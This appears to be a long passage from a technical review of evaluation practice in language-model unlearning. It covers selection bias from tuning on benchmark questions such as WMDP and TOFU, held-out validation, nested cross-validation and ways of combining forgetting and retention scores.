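A team can estimate $r$ from its own answer files. If $d$ is the share of questions that only one of two equally accurate candidates answers correctly, the bias is $m_k\sqrt{d/2n}$. At 30% accuracy, $r = 0.6$ corresponds to a $d$ of about 17%.

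The value 0.6 comes from image classification. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. At their average accuracy of 75.6%, this gives a correlation of about 0.6. An automatic search over network designs on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures, gives nearly the same value. A correlation of this size removes a little more than a third of the bias.

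The correlation between unlearned models could be far from 0.6 in either direction. Two similar configurations that leave much of the knowledge in place will agree on most questions. Two models that guess independently have a correlation near zero, so the bias is close to its full size. But if the damaged models all answer every question with the same letter, their scores are identical and selecting among them adds no bias. Unlearning papers rarely publish the model answers needed to tell these cases apart, so $r = 0$ is the cautious assumption.

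### What makes the bias smaller or larger

The bias nearly disappears when one configuration is clearly best and the test is large enough to identify it. Suppose one candidate has a true accuracy of 26% and the other 26 have 32%. On 1,273 questions, the lowest of the 26 weaker candidates scores about 29.4%, so the best one is almost always selected. On 100 questions, the lowest of the weaker candidates scores about 23%, and if the errors are independent, the best one is selected only about one time in four. A small test therefore exaggerates the forgetting and usually selects the wrong model.

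In real searches, often only a few settings have a plausible chance of being selected. Most of the RMU settings that Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried, for example, had no such chance.

A model that has lost the knowledge scores about 25%, which is chance, however strong the unlearning setting, so strong settings have almost the same true accuracy. If 27 models were all guessing, the lowest score among them would average 22.6% on the biology questions. Selection therefore barely weakens the claim that such a model has forgotten the material, but the ranking of methods near chance is mostly due to luck.

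The number of candidates includes everything the team compared. Saving ten checkpoints from each of 27 configurations gives 270 candidates and raises the bias from 2.6 points to at most 3.7. The real increase is probably smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints give similar answers. Trying several seeds or prompt wordings also adds candidates. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) runs 50 trials per method on TOFU's 10% task, so $m_k$ is 2.25. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, so having few questions increases it more than having many candidates.

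The formula assumes that the team fixed its list of configurations in advance. The bias can be larger if each new trial depends on earlier test scores. Mania and colleagues note that the worst error among $k$ models grows like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for a fixed list, but that selectively combining models by their test scores can raise it to $\sqrt{k/n}$. The weight mixing in *UnlearningSoup* depends on earlier scores, but it involves so few steps that the extra bias is probably small.

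Selection inflates forgetting less when the reported score differs from the one used for selection. *Learning What to Forget* chooses configurations by extraction strength, then uses a language model to judge only the final checkpoints. The bias in the judged score is roughly the value the bias formula gives for that score, multiplied by the correlation between the errors of the two scores. That correlation is zero if the reported score comes from questions drawn independently of those used for selection.

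TOFU's forget quality can gain even more from selection, because it is a p-value. Koh and colleagues chose the weight on their forget loss by balancing forget quality against lost utility, both of which they report as results. If nine settings all matched the retain model perfectly and their p-values were independent, each would average 0.5, but the highest would average 0.9. The real effect is smaller because the settings are tested on the same questions, which makes their p-values correlated.

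### Luck in the retention score

Many searches also require a minimum level of retention. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) keeps only configurations whose MMLU accuracy is at least 95% of the original model's, then selects the one with the lowest WMDP accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues use a similar rule with a 99% minimum.

The retention floor adds a second selection effect. Configurations that forget more usually lose more general ability too, so the selected one tends to be close to the floor, where passing depends on luck. A configuration whose true retention is exactly at the floor passes half the time, and when it does, its measured retention is on average 0.8 standard errors too high. One whose true retention is one standard error below the floor passes 16% of the time, and its measured retention is then on average 1.5 standard errors too high.

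On the full MMLU, these errors are only 0.3 and 0.6 points, but they matter more on a small retention test. If 200 questions remained after SAEBench's filtering, a configuration that truly spoiled 2% of the answers would still pass the 99% floor about one time in eleven, and each autoencoder gets 16 attempts. The published model can then look too good on both scores, because chance lowered its accuracy on the forgetting questions and raised it on the retention questions.

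Some rules avoid this problem. On MUSE, *SEPS* (2025) halts a run once retention falls below the retain model's, and otherwise uses the tenth epoch. This rule doesn't use the forgetting score, so it is unlikely to select a checkpoint whose score is low by luck. *LLM unbranding* (2026), which makes models forget commercial brands, applies its quality floors to separate validation prompts, so lucky scores there don't carry over to the test.

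### Settings fitted to the questions

The formula covers only luck, because it assumes that a candidate's expected score on the test questions equals its expected score on fresh ones. Training on the test questions breaks this assumption. *EvoMU* (2026), which searches automatically for better loss functions, uses the WMDP biology questions as its forget set and then reports accuracy on them. A model trained this way could learn to avoid the right letter on those 1,273 questions while keeping the knowledge behind them. In the extreme case, it would score 0% on the test and as well as before on new questions. The formula puts no limit on this gap, and adding questions to the test wouldn't remove it if the model also trained on the added questions.

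*RepSelect* is a milder case. It unlearns on three paraphrases of every question, including the 95 it later uses for testing. Those 95 are held out from an attacker who retrains the model to recover the lost knowledge, but not from the unlearning. This is reasonable for testing whether particular facts stay forgotten, but it doesn't measure how much the model has forgotten about dangerous biology that the questions don't cover.

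### Measurements from other fields

No unlearning study appears to have measured selection bias directly, for example by testing the winner of a search on newly written WMDP questions. The closest measurements come from image classification and language tasks. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) trained 36,000 models. For each of eight architectures per benchmark, it drew 30 random splits of the data and trained 30 random configurations on each split. It then compared the test accuracy of the configuration with the best test score with that of the configuration with the best validation score. The difference closely approximates selection bias.

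| Benchmark | Mean gain from tuning on the test set, by architecture (points) | Runs with no gain | Changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% | None |
| MNIST-1D (digits as one-dimensional signals) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% | None |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% | One neighbouring pair |

When there was no gain, both rules had nearly always picked the same configuration. The gains were mostly smaller than the spread between repeated runs and were similar across architectures. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if every method does it, and that researchers should report it openly. They also trained models directly on the test data and got accuracies of 98.9% to 100%, so training on the test questions raises accuracy far more than using them to choose a configuration.

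MRPC is the benchmark most like unlearning, since it involves briefly training a finished language model and then testing it on a small dataset. Its gains are also close to the 1.6 points that the formula gives for 27 candidates on WMDP biology with $r = 0.6$. But the study used random search with a fixed list of trials, and it acknowledges that manual tuning based on earlier results could produce larger gains. It also selected for high scores, where one configuration often stood out, rather than for chance-level scores, where many configurations are equal.

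Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) provide the best-known evidence that benchmarks remain valid after repeated use, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets from the original sources and retested about a decade of models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Better models lost less, whereas overuse of the old test sets should have hurt the newest models most, since they came after the most tuning. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. An earlier version of the experiment, reported by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, had similar results. The likely cause of the drop in accuracy was that the new images were slightly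 harder.

This is weak reassurance for unlearning. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, and the test had 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that a test of that size can measure more than 250,000 models to within one point, even without accounting for similarity between the models. On WMDP's biology questions, the margin for a single model is already 2.5 points. The experiment does show why a team would need to test the original model and several unlearned ones on both old and new WMDP questions. If an unlearned model scored higher on the new questions, they might simply be easier.

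Metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, is a less comforting precedent. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that most papers had no validation set. Many researchers checked test accuracy regularly during training and reported the best value, which is equivalent to choosing an unlearning checkpoint by its score on the test questions. Musgrave and colleagues retested 14 methods, tuning each by cross-validation within the training classes and averaging ten runs. Researchers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. In the retest, the contrastive loss had the highest top-match accuracy on a dataset of bird photographs, at 68.1%, and the newer methods were only modestly better on the other two datasets.

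Selection on the test set does not fully explain this. Some metric learning papers used stronger networks than the methods they compared against, and many copied poor results for older methods without rerunning them. Unlearning resembles metric learning in combining test-set tuning with weakly tuned competing methods, so the metric learning results show what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate selection bias alone.

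Domain generalization also resembles unlearning in that it has no natural validation set. Researchers train a classifier on, say, photographs and paintings and test it on cartoons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gave each of nine algorithms 20 random configurations and compared several ways of choosing among them. Choosing with data from the test domain raised average accuracy by about 2 points over choosing with data from the training domains. This gain is a real improvement from choosing with more relevant data rather than selection bias, because the paper chose configurations on one part of the test domain and measured accuracy on another.

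The choice of rule also changed the ranking. The algorithm IRM ranked second to last when selection used training-domain data and second when it used test-domain data. Under either rule, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point. Unlearning has the same difficulty, because the training loss is a poor guide and other questions may not match the test. The stable rankings that Fregonara and colleagues found with validation and test data from the same source may therefore not carry over.

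### Which reported results selection could explain

Selection can't explain the large drops on WMDP, as long as the model didn't train on the questions. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy by 32.5 points. Even if that model was the best of 1,000 equally good and independent candidates, selection would account for only about 4 points of the drop, leaving a true drop of about 28. The 15.8-point drop on cybersecurity would shrink by about 3 points. In *UnlearningSoup*, seven methods lowered the combined accuracy from 52.8% to between 26.6% and 29.0%, and selecting among six runs per method could account for about one point of each drop.

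Small drops are less reliable evidence of forgetting. LLMU's biology score fell by only 4.2 points. If Li and colleagues chose the best of its 36 configurations by that score, up to 2.9 points of the drop could be luck.

Chance could explain most of the differences between good methods. In *UnlearningSoup*, the best five of the seven methods score between 26.6% and 27.7%. Each method had the same number of runs, so the average bias largely cancels out, but one method's selected run may still have been luckier than another's. Even without selection, the margin of error for a difference between two such scores is about 2.2 points, so the five can't be ranked on these results. Their MMLU scores range from 44.4% to 52.6%, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

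The bias no longer cancels when one method had a longer search than another. If a paper reports the best of 27 configurations of its own method but runs an equally good competitor once with published settings, its method will lead by an average of 2.6 points on the biology questions when errors are independent. When errors are correlated at 0.6, the average lead is 1.6 points on those questions and nearly 6 on a test of 100 questions.

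## Held-out validation and the case for tuning on the forget set

The standard way to prevent selection bias is to choose the configuration on validation questions and compute the published score on test questions not used in that choice. Few unlearning papers do this. Some researchers consider this a serious fault, while OpenUnlearning's developers, who maintain the shared code library, argue that some tasks don't need a separate set. Specifying what claim the score should support resolves much of the disagreement.

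### The argument for tuning on the forget set

Dorna and colleagues make their argument in a few sentences of an appendix. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. In most machine learning, researchers keep test data out of tuning because they want to know how the model will do on data it has never seen.
2. In TOFU and MUSE, the goal is to erase one particular collection of data, and the team has that collection.
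3. The model's behaviour on the collection is therefore the goal itself, not an estimate of something wider.
4. A developer can check the model against the collection before release and keep adjusting until the data is gone, so tuning on it is permissible.

They leave the third step unstated, but the conclusion depends on it.

Dorna and colleagues follow this reasoning in their own comparison of methods on TOFU. For each method, they pick the trial with the best combination of utility and memorisation. The memorisation score covers extraction strength, exact memorisation (the share of an answer's words that the model predicts correctly), the probability of a reworded answer, and the truth ratio, all computed on the forget set. The same score also counts towards the final ranking. They acknowledge that nobody has settled whether selection and leaderboards need different measures.

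The appendix makes this case only for TOFU and MUSE. The second step of the argument fails for WMDP, which the paper elsewhere classes as "open-ended" unlearning because it aims to remove a broad concept instead of particular training data.

### Two objections

Unlearning methods may not use the WMDP questions, a rule that counts against tuning on the forget set. But Li and colleagues present this rule as a difference from unlearning for copyright or privacy, so their position is compatible with the argument for such tuning on TOFU and MUSE.

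Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) raise a broader objection in *Position*. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% measured success with one set of questions about the forgotten material and another about everything else. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, accounted for 31% of the papers. They argue that benchmarks without held-out questions encourage researchers to fit their methods to the test, intentionally or not.

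They describe two ways this happens. Some methods filter the model's inputs or outputs without changing its weights. To design a filter, researchers need to know what the questions look like, and the test questions are the only examples they have. In other cases, the benchmark names a topic to forget without specifying the data, so the test questions become the definition of the topic.

For TOFU, Thaker and colleagues built a filter that returns a refusal whenever the question or the answer contains a forgotten author's full name. It blocked every forget-set question in the 1% and 5% tasks and 99.7% in the 10% task, where it missed one pair that gave only a surname. It blocked no questions about the other authors. The filter works because nearly every question-answer pair in TOFU includes the author's full name.

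The WMDP example is a published method called ECO, which trains a classifier to recognise questions about the forgotten topic, then distorts the model's input for those questions. The first version of the ECO paper trained this classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of on the forget set. The standard scoring program puts a sentence naming the subject in front of each question, and the classifier had learned to look for the word "college", which is common in MMLU's subject names and absent from WMDP's. It sorted the questions perfectly with that sentence in place, but its accuracy without it was 37%, worse than guessing.

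A held-out set helps only if researchers don't train on it. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, comes with a separate test set, but Thaker and colleagues found that some researchers had trained on the test set and then reported results on it.

### Deleting 400 listed facts

Suppose a company has to delete 400 listed facts, the number in TOFU's 10% task, and claims only that the released model no longer gives these 400 answers to these 400 questions. In that case, Dorna and colleagues are right. The 400 questions are the whole population, so the score is not an estimate of accuracy on a wider set. The company can compare 27 configurations on all 400 and choose the one that gives the fewest answers without biasing the result, which is ordinary quality control. Keeping 200 of the facts out of the search would only leave the company with less information for its choice.

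A paper that recommends a method makes a wider claim, because its readers have other data to delete. Those readers can also tune on their own forget sets, so a score obtained after tuning is a reasonable forecast of their results if their search is as thorough as the paper's. The forecast's weakness is that it rests on a single set of 20 invented authors. Repeating the whole procedure, including tuning, on other sets of authors would do more to fix this than holding back some of the questions.

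The argument doesn't extend to retention. A company can list what the model should forget, but nobody can list everything it should still know, so retention questions are always a sample. Dorna and colleagues tune on utility as well as memorisation, so the winning trial's utility score is probably somewhat inflated, for the reasons given in the previous section. Even when the facts to be forgotten are listed, a careful team would select a trial using one set of retention questions and report results on another.

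The second set should include kinds of questions that the first lacks. Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forget set invents an answer about the forgotten author and answers correctly about the retained one. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either question, and ECO answered both correctly, including the one about the forgotten author. On single questions, both methods had retained most of what they should. Gradient ascent scored lower on single questions, but its score hardly changed on the pairs, so the original test was misleading about which methods preserve knowledge.

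### Paraphrases of a listed fact

A forget set lists facts in particular words, but people can ask about the same fact in countless ways. If the company claims that the model has lost the facts, the forget set is no longer the whole population, only a sample of the possible wordings. The name filter blocks nearly all of TOFU's forget-set questions without removing any facts from the model, and a question that describes the author without a name may well get through.

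Dorna and colleagues recognise the problem and cite an experiment in which simple paraphrases raised an unlearned model's scores tenfold. Their memorisation score includes reworded answers, which makes it harder for a method to succeed by suppressing only one wording. But they tune on that score, so those rewordings can't serve as a held-out test.

The solution is to hold out wordings instead of facts. A team writes several paraphrases of every question, tunes on some of them, and reports results only on the rest. This lets the team use all 400 facts for tuning, as the company would want. A language model can write the paraphrases, so the main work is checking that they keep the original meaning.

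The test doesn't need many wordings per fact. Suppose the model reveals each fact in response to 10% of wordings. Testing one new wording for each of the 400 facts measures the leak rate with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/400}$, or 1.5 percentage points. Two wordings per fact reduce it to 1.1 points. These figures apply to a claim about the 400 listed facts. A claim about other facts would also need to allow for differences between facts, a source of error that more paraphrases can't reduce.

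Some papers count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails to recall it on every paraphrase. This is a sensible standard for privacy, but the score depends on how many paraphrases the team tried. If each paraphrase independently leaks a fact 10% of the time, testing five paraphrases would expose 41% of the facts, and testing ten would expose 65%. Such scores are comparable only when they use the same number of paraphrases.

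### Removing knowledge that 1,273 questions only sample

The third step of the argument doesn't hold for WMDP, because nobody needs a model that fails its 1,273 biology questions in particular. After a search over 27 configurations, the one that scores best on the test questions will look two or three points better than it is, on average. Dorna and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but many papers tune on WMDP as though the argument for TOFU applied to it too.

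Randomly splitting the questions into validation and test sets protects against luck with particular questions, but not against shortcuts that work on every question. ECO exploited a feature that all the questions share, and a random split would not have caught this because the sentence with the subject name appears in both halves.

An experiment by Thaker and colleagues shows both the value and the limits of a random split. They trained a simple classifier to separate WMDP questions from MMLU questions. When trained on WMDP's forget set, it did no better than chance, probably because the scraped articles in that set look nothing like multiple-choice questions. They then trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half.

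| Accuracy after filtering, % | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, including the training half | 32.8 | 40.5 | 55.7 |
| Held-out half only | 31.7 | 39.8 | 54.1 |

The filter worked about as well on the held-out half as on the full set, so it had not merely memorised its training questions. Its biology score is close to RMU's. All the held-out questions have the same format, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filter would recognise a request for the same knowledge in an ordinary conversation.

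Thaker and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks provide held-out questions in formats that researchers have not seen, such as short answers alongside multiple choice. To test how well RMU preserves knowledge outside the forget set, they replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget set. This change should not make the questions harder, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better with it. After RMU, the model's accuracy on the changed questions fell to near chance. A team that tuned on ordinary MMLU questions would not have detected this problem, no matter how many of them it held out.

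The same experiment supports a moderate case for tuning. The filter failed completely when it had no questions to learn from, and Thaker and colleagues point out that a real service could use its users' questions to train one. Banning all contact with realistic questions would therefore rule out methods that could work in practice. It would be better to give researchers some of the questions openly and compute the published score on the rest.

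### Choosing without a retain model

Dorna and colleagues also limit the scores a team may use for selection to those a real developer could compute. This excludes TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's privacy score, which both compare the unlearned model with a retain model. A developer who had a retain model could release it instead of unlearning. The rule also excludes tests that need fresh text from the same distribution as the forget set, such as unpublished articles in the same style, because developers usually don't have such text.

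The rule is stricter than some current practice. MUSE stops its runs by comparing them with a retain model, and Koh and colleagues used forget quality to set the weight on their forget loss. Results tuned this way may be better than a developer could achieve.

However, a search without a retain model has no natural stopping point. A model that never saw the forget set can still guess some answers, so perfect forgetting doesn't mean the lowest possible memorisation. Dorna and colleagues compared methods using a score that is higher when the model has memorised less. The retain model scored 0.31 and gradient difference scored 0.97. Gradient difference did well under the selection rule because it forgot far more than it should have. The privacy score for gradient difference, which measures similarity to the retain model, was about 0.003 out of 1. Dorna and colleagues conclude that a method needs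 a way to detect when the model is back in its "default" state.

A benchmark could supply that information without giving a team anything a developer would lack. TOFU has 200 invented authors, so a team could tune on one group with a retain model, fix the settings, and then unlearn a different group. A developer could do the same by adding invented facts to a copy of the model and tuning on those. This works only if good settings for one group are also good for another. A few short runs would show whether they are.

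### Three designs from 2026

*LLM unbranding*, which tries to stop language models from mentioning or hinting at 20 commercial brands, has the most complete separation. It divides its prompts into training, validation and evaluation sets that share no questions. The validation set has 40 prompts for each brand: 20 in the same format as the training prompts, ten from five other categories, and ten that describe everyday scenes. It also has 100 general instructions for each product domain and 20 questions about world facts. The core evaluation set has 5,378 prompts.

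For each of the weight-changing methods, such as gradient ascent, the search covers five learning rates and up to eight passes through the data, which gives 40 possible configurations per brand. It rejects any configuration whose answers fall below 4.5 out of 5 for quality on any part of the validation set. Among the others, it picks the one with the highest weighted total

$$S = 0.25\,(1-N) + 0.25\,(1-H) + 0.3\,R + 0.2\,W$$

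where $N$ is the share of answers that name the brand and $H$ the share that give it away indirectly, for example through a slogan. $R$ and $W$ are the shares of correct answers on the general instructions and the world facts. If no configuration passes the quality floor, the choice is among the three with the best quality.

Choosing a configuration with forty validation prompts is noisy. If a model names the brand in half of its answers, the 95% margin on that rate is about 15 points either way. That is precise enough to identify broken models but not to reliably separate similar ones. The noise may lead to choosing a worse configuration, but it doesn't inflate the published result.

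However, separate questions don't guarantee a fair comparison. The paper's own method, MUTE, leaves the weights unchanged and searches for an instruction that tells the model to avoid the brand. It tries up to 96 instructions per brand and model and scores them on the training prompts without considering answer quality. On Mistral-7B, MUTE's average quality on the evaluation set was 4.12. A competing configuration with that quality on the validation prompts would normally have been rejected, and a stronger configuration might have suppressed more brand names. On the other three models, MUTE's quality was 4.5 or higher, so the difference in rules probably matters less there.

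*Learning What to Forget* uses different measures for tuning and reporting, rather than different questions. It tunes every method on a quick substitute score, the extraction strength on the retain set minus that on the forget set. It then reports "unlearning quality", which is based on a language model's judgments of answers to paraphrased questions. This is the percentage reduction in the judged score on the forget set, taking the worst case over paraphrases, minus the percentage loss on the retain set. The table shows four methods, including the paper's own ATWU, on TOFU's 10% task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

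| Method | Substitute score, for tuning | Unlearning quality, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| FUNDIAL | 0.712 | 35.4 |
| WGA | 0.696 | 41.5 |
| SatImp | 0.704 | 60.7 |
| ATWU | 0.717 | 78.1 |

The substitute scores are nearly equal, but the reported scores differ by a factor of two. This is good evidence that a model can lose the original wording and keep the fact. It also means that selecting on the substitute score can't have inflated the reported score much.

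The weak relationship between the two scores is also the design's main drawback. If the substitute score can't distinguish 35 from 78, it probably can't find each method's best configuration either. FUNDIAL may be a weak method, or the search may have missed settings that would have done better on paraphrases. A team could reduce this risk by using the quick score to shortlist about five configurations and then judging those on validation paraphrases. Each final evaluation was run only once because of computing and judge costs, so even a short second stage would have been a significant expense.

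The paper also gives a good reason to tune thoroughly. With enough trials, several older methods did markedly better than earlier papers had reported, which a rule that discouraged tuning would have hidden. RMU reached an unlearning quality of 85.9 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against 91.7 for ATWU.

In their audit of a diffusion language model, which writes by gradually filling in masked text, Seo and Kim chose how strongly to suppress the forgotten topic without using the forgetting test. They used 461 MMLU questions to train the model to keep its general knowledge and another 1,029, from all 57 subjects, for validation. They removed validation questions that exactly matched a training or test question. They then chose the strength whose MMLU accuracy came closest to two points below the original model's. Because they didn't use the cybersecurity questions to make this choice,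 the model's low score on them can't be a result of selecting a strength that happened to suit those particular questions.

Choosing by retention is also noisy. At an accuracy of about 65%, the 95% margin of error on 1,029 questions is 2.9 points, larger than the two-point loss Seo and Kim were aiming for. Comparing the two models question by question shrinks the margin to about 1.5 points if they differ on 6% of the questions. None of the strengths Seo and Kim tried met the target exactly, and they say so instead of presenting the methods as equal on retention.

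They had also looked at the model's written answers to 25 cybersecurity questions in an early trial, so they dropped these questions from their later comparison of seeds and scored the models on the remaining 17,685 WMDP and MMLU questions. Dropping them barely changed the original model's accuracy.

### Splitting by topic or source

If a team splits its questions at random, a validation question and a test question may come from the same research paper and ask for nearly the same fact. A configuration that happens to remove that paper's content will then do well on both, which makes the test less informative. Keeping all questions from one source on the same side of the split prevents this, but it requires a record of which source each question came from.

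Splitting by topic is a harder test. Li and colleagues sort the biology questions into six topics, including 228 questions on viral vectors, 233 on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and 135 on wider access to pathogens. A team could choose its configuration on four topics and report results on the remaining two. If forgetting is much weaker on those two, the search has probably favoured settings that suit the first four.

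Neither split fully tests the original aim of WMDP, because the forget set includes the papers behind the questions. Even if a question wasn't used in tuning, the model has trained to forget the question's source paper. To test whether a method removes an area of knowledge from limited samples, a team would also have to leave the test topic's papers out of the forget set, unlearn on papers about the other five topics, and check whether accuracy on the sixth falls too.

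This needs new unlearning runs for every topic, which is practical for a small model. Running 27 configurations for each of six topics would take about 26 hours at the speed Ling and colleagues measured for RMU on Zephyr-7B, with most of that time spent on evaluation. The result would be hard to interpret without a retention test on neighbouring subjects, since a method that damages the model's knowledge of all of biology would pass easily.

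A team can also tune on a different subject. Li and colleagues published textbook passages for unlearning economics, law and physics, with the matching MMLU questions as the test. A team could choose its settings on these tasks and then run the method once on biology, leaving all 1,273 biology questions for the final score. The settings may not suit biology as well as ones chosen for it, so the score would probably understate what the method can do.

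### Nested cross-validation

A single split leaves half of the questions out of the final score. Nested cross-validation uses every question for testing without letting any question influence the choice of the model that answers it. The team divides the questions into, say, ten groups. It sets the first group aside, finds the configuration with the lowest accuracy on the other nine, and records how that configuration does on the first group. It repeats this for each group and averages the results:

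$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{f=1}^{10}\;\sum_{i \in f} y_i(\hat c_{-f})$$

Here $\hat c_{-f}$ is the configuration selected when group $f$ is left out, and $y_i(c)$ is 1 if configuration $c$ answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If 27 equally good configurations each have a true accuracy of 30%, the cross-validated score averages 30%, instead of the 27.4% calculated earlier for the lowest ordinary score.

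In many fields this method takes a lot of compute because each round requires new training. On WMDP it can add almost none. Methods such as RMU don't train on the questions, so the 27 models stay the same in every round. The team scores all of them on all the questions once, as it would have done anyway, and calculates each round's results from the saved answers. A method that learns from the questions, such as the classifier that Thaker and colleagues trained, would need new training in every round. If the groups are WMDP's six topics or sets of source papers instead of random draws, the same calculation also tests whether the choice carries over to new topics or papers.

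The result describes the whole procedure of searching and choosing rather than one particular model, because different rounds may pick different configurations. If the same configuration wins nearly every round, the distinction hardly matters, and the margin of error is close to the usual 2.5 points. If the chosen configuration keeps changing, the margin can be as wide as with a simple split. In that case, a team releasing a single model would do better to test that model on new questions.

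Cross-validation also can't remove the influence of earlier decisions. If researchers spent several months developing the method using scores on all 1,273 questions, those questions have already influenced every candidate.

### What held-out questions cost

The most visible drawback of held-out validation is a wider confidence interval. The table shows the 95% margin of error for RMU's biology accuracy of 31.2% with different numbers of test questions.

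| Test questions | Number | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP biology | 1,273 | ±2.5 |
| A random half | 636 | ±3.6 |
| Two topics (viral vectors and more dangerous pathogens) | 461 | ±4.2 |
| One topic (viral vectors) | 228 | ±6.0 |
| Li and colleagues' private questions | 122 | ±8.2 |

Whether a simple split is worth the wider margin of error depends on how many candidates the search covers. With 27 candidates that have a true accuracy of 30% and independent errors, the lowest score on all 1,273 questions is typically off by 2.6 points, counting bias and random error together (as a root mean square), and a score on a held-out half is off by 1.8. With only seven candidates whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the figures are 1.6 and 1.8, so the split makes the score slightly less accurate. Even when a split helps a single paper little or makes its score slightly less accurate,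 one reason to use it is that random errors tend to cancel out when readers compare many papers, while selection bias always makes forgetting look better.

The private questions in the last row are WMDP's closest equivalent to an independent test. While preparing the benchmark, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information. They later used these questions to test Zephyr-7B before and after RMU. Both times, accuracy was similar on the private and public questions, and Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

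The result is encouraging, since the model clearly lost much of this more dangerous knowledge too. But with only 122 private questions, the margin of error on the difference between the private and public scores is about 9 points, so the comparison can rule out only large gaps. If the unlearned model truly did 5 points better on the private questions, a comparison of this size would miss it about four times in five. It would miss a selection bias of two or three points even more often. The private questions are also not a random sample, because Li and colleagues set them aside for being more sensitive. A gap between the two scores could therefore come from selection, from the difficulty of the questions, or from weaker forgetting of the most dangerous material.

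Writing new validation questions would avoid splitting the existing ones. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $55 for each of its 3,668 questions. At that rate, 640 new biology questions for validation would cost about $35,000 and leave all 1,273 existing ones for testing. That is a lot for one research group but little for a resource the whole field could share. The new questions would be most useful if some required written answers instead of a letter choice.

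## Combining forgetting and retention into one score

Every candidate in a search has at least two scores, one for forgetting and one for retention, and the candidate that scores best on one is rarely the best on the other. To choose automatically, a team has to combine the two scores. The formula determines how much retention the team will give up for a little more forgetting, but few papers state this trade-off.

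### The formulas and their exchange rates

Let $F$ be the share of the forget knowledge that a model still has, $E = 1 - F$ the share it has lost, and $R$ the share of other knowledge that it keeps. A perfect result has $E = R = 1$. The most common combined score is the harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{2}{1/E + 1/R} = \frac{2ER}{E+R}$$

It falls towards zero if either the forgetting score or the retention score does. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual reason for choosing it over the ordinary average, which is that a high score on one can't mask a low score on the other.

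The deviation score described earlier, $100\sqrt{F^2 + (1-R)^2}$, is the distance from the perfect result, so lower is better. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it on the grounds that the two goals are equally important. A third approach, used in SAEBench, takes the lowest forget accuracy among the candidates that stay above a minimum level of retention.

Suppose model A keeps 5% of the forget knowledge and 60% of the rest, while model B keeps 40% and 95%. The deviation score is $100\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.40^2} = 40.3$ for A and $100\sqrt{0.40^2 + 0.05^2} = 40.3$ for B. The harmonic mean is $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.60 / 1.55 = 0.74$ for both. The models tie on both scores even though A is badly damaged and B still has much of the knowledge it was meant to forget. This happens because both formulas treat $E$ and $R$ alike, and B is A with the two values swapped.

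*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) found a tie like this in practice when it compared ten methods on models that handle both images and text. Gradient difference and MIP-Editor tied for the highest overall score, but gradient difference produced the most forgetting, while MIP-Editor preserved more of the model's general ability.

The exchange rate of a score is the number of retention points that offset one point of forgetting. For a score $S$ that combines forgetting $E$ and retention $R$, it equals $(\partial S/\partial E)/(\partial S/\partial R)$, and for most formulas it depends on the model.

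| Score | Exchange rate | At model A | At model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | $R/E$ | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Harmonic mean | $(R/E)^2$ | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Deviation score | $F/(1-R)$ | 0.125 | 8 |

Under the deviation score, one more point of forgetting improves A's score as much as an eighth of a point of retention would, and B's as much as eight points would. The two goals therefore have "equal importance" only when a model's two shortfalls are the same size. Otherwise, reducing the larger shortfall improves the score more. That may be sensible for many purposes, but it assumes users have the same priority. For example, someone removing weapons knowledge may care about removing the last 5% as much as the first.

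A floor on retention makes the trade-off more abrupt. Any gain in forgetting, however small, justifies any loss of retention that stays above the floor, but no gain justifies falling below it. With a floor of 90%, the rule picks B, and with a floor of 50% it picks A. Readers can at least see the chosen floor and dispute it.

The rates also depend on what counts as zero, because guessing earns about 25% on a four-option test. If a team puts raw accuracies into the harmonic mean, using one minus biology accuracy for $E$ and MMLU accuracy for $R$, the original Zephyr-7B scores 0.45 and the version after RMU scores 0.62. If it counts only accuracy above chance, as a share of the original model's, the scores are 0 and 0.90. The harmonic mean guards against a ruined model only if that model's retention rate is close to zero. *Forget What Comes Next* ensures this on WMDP by counting only MMLU accuracy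 above 25%.

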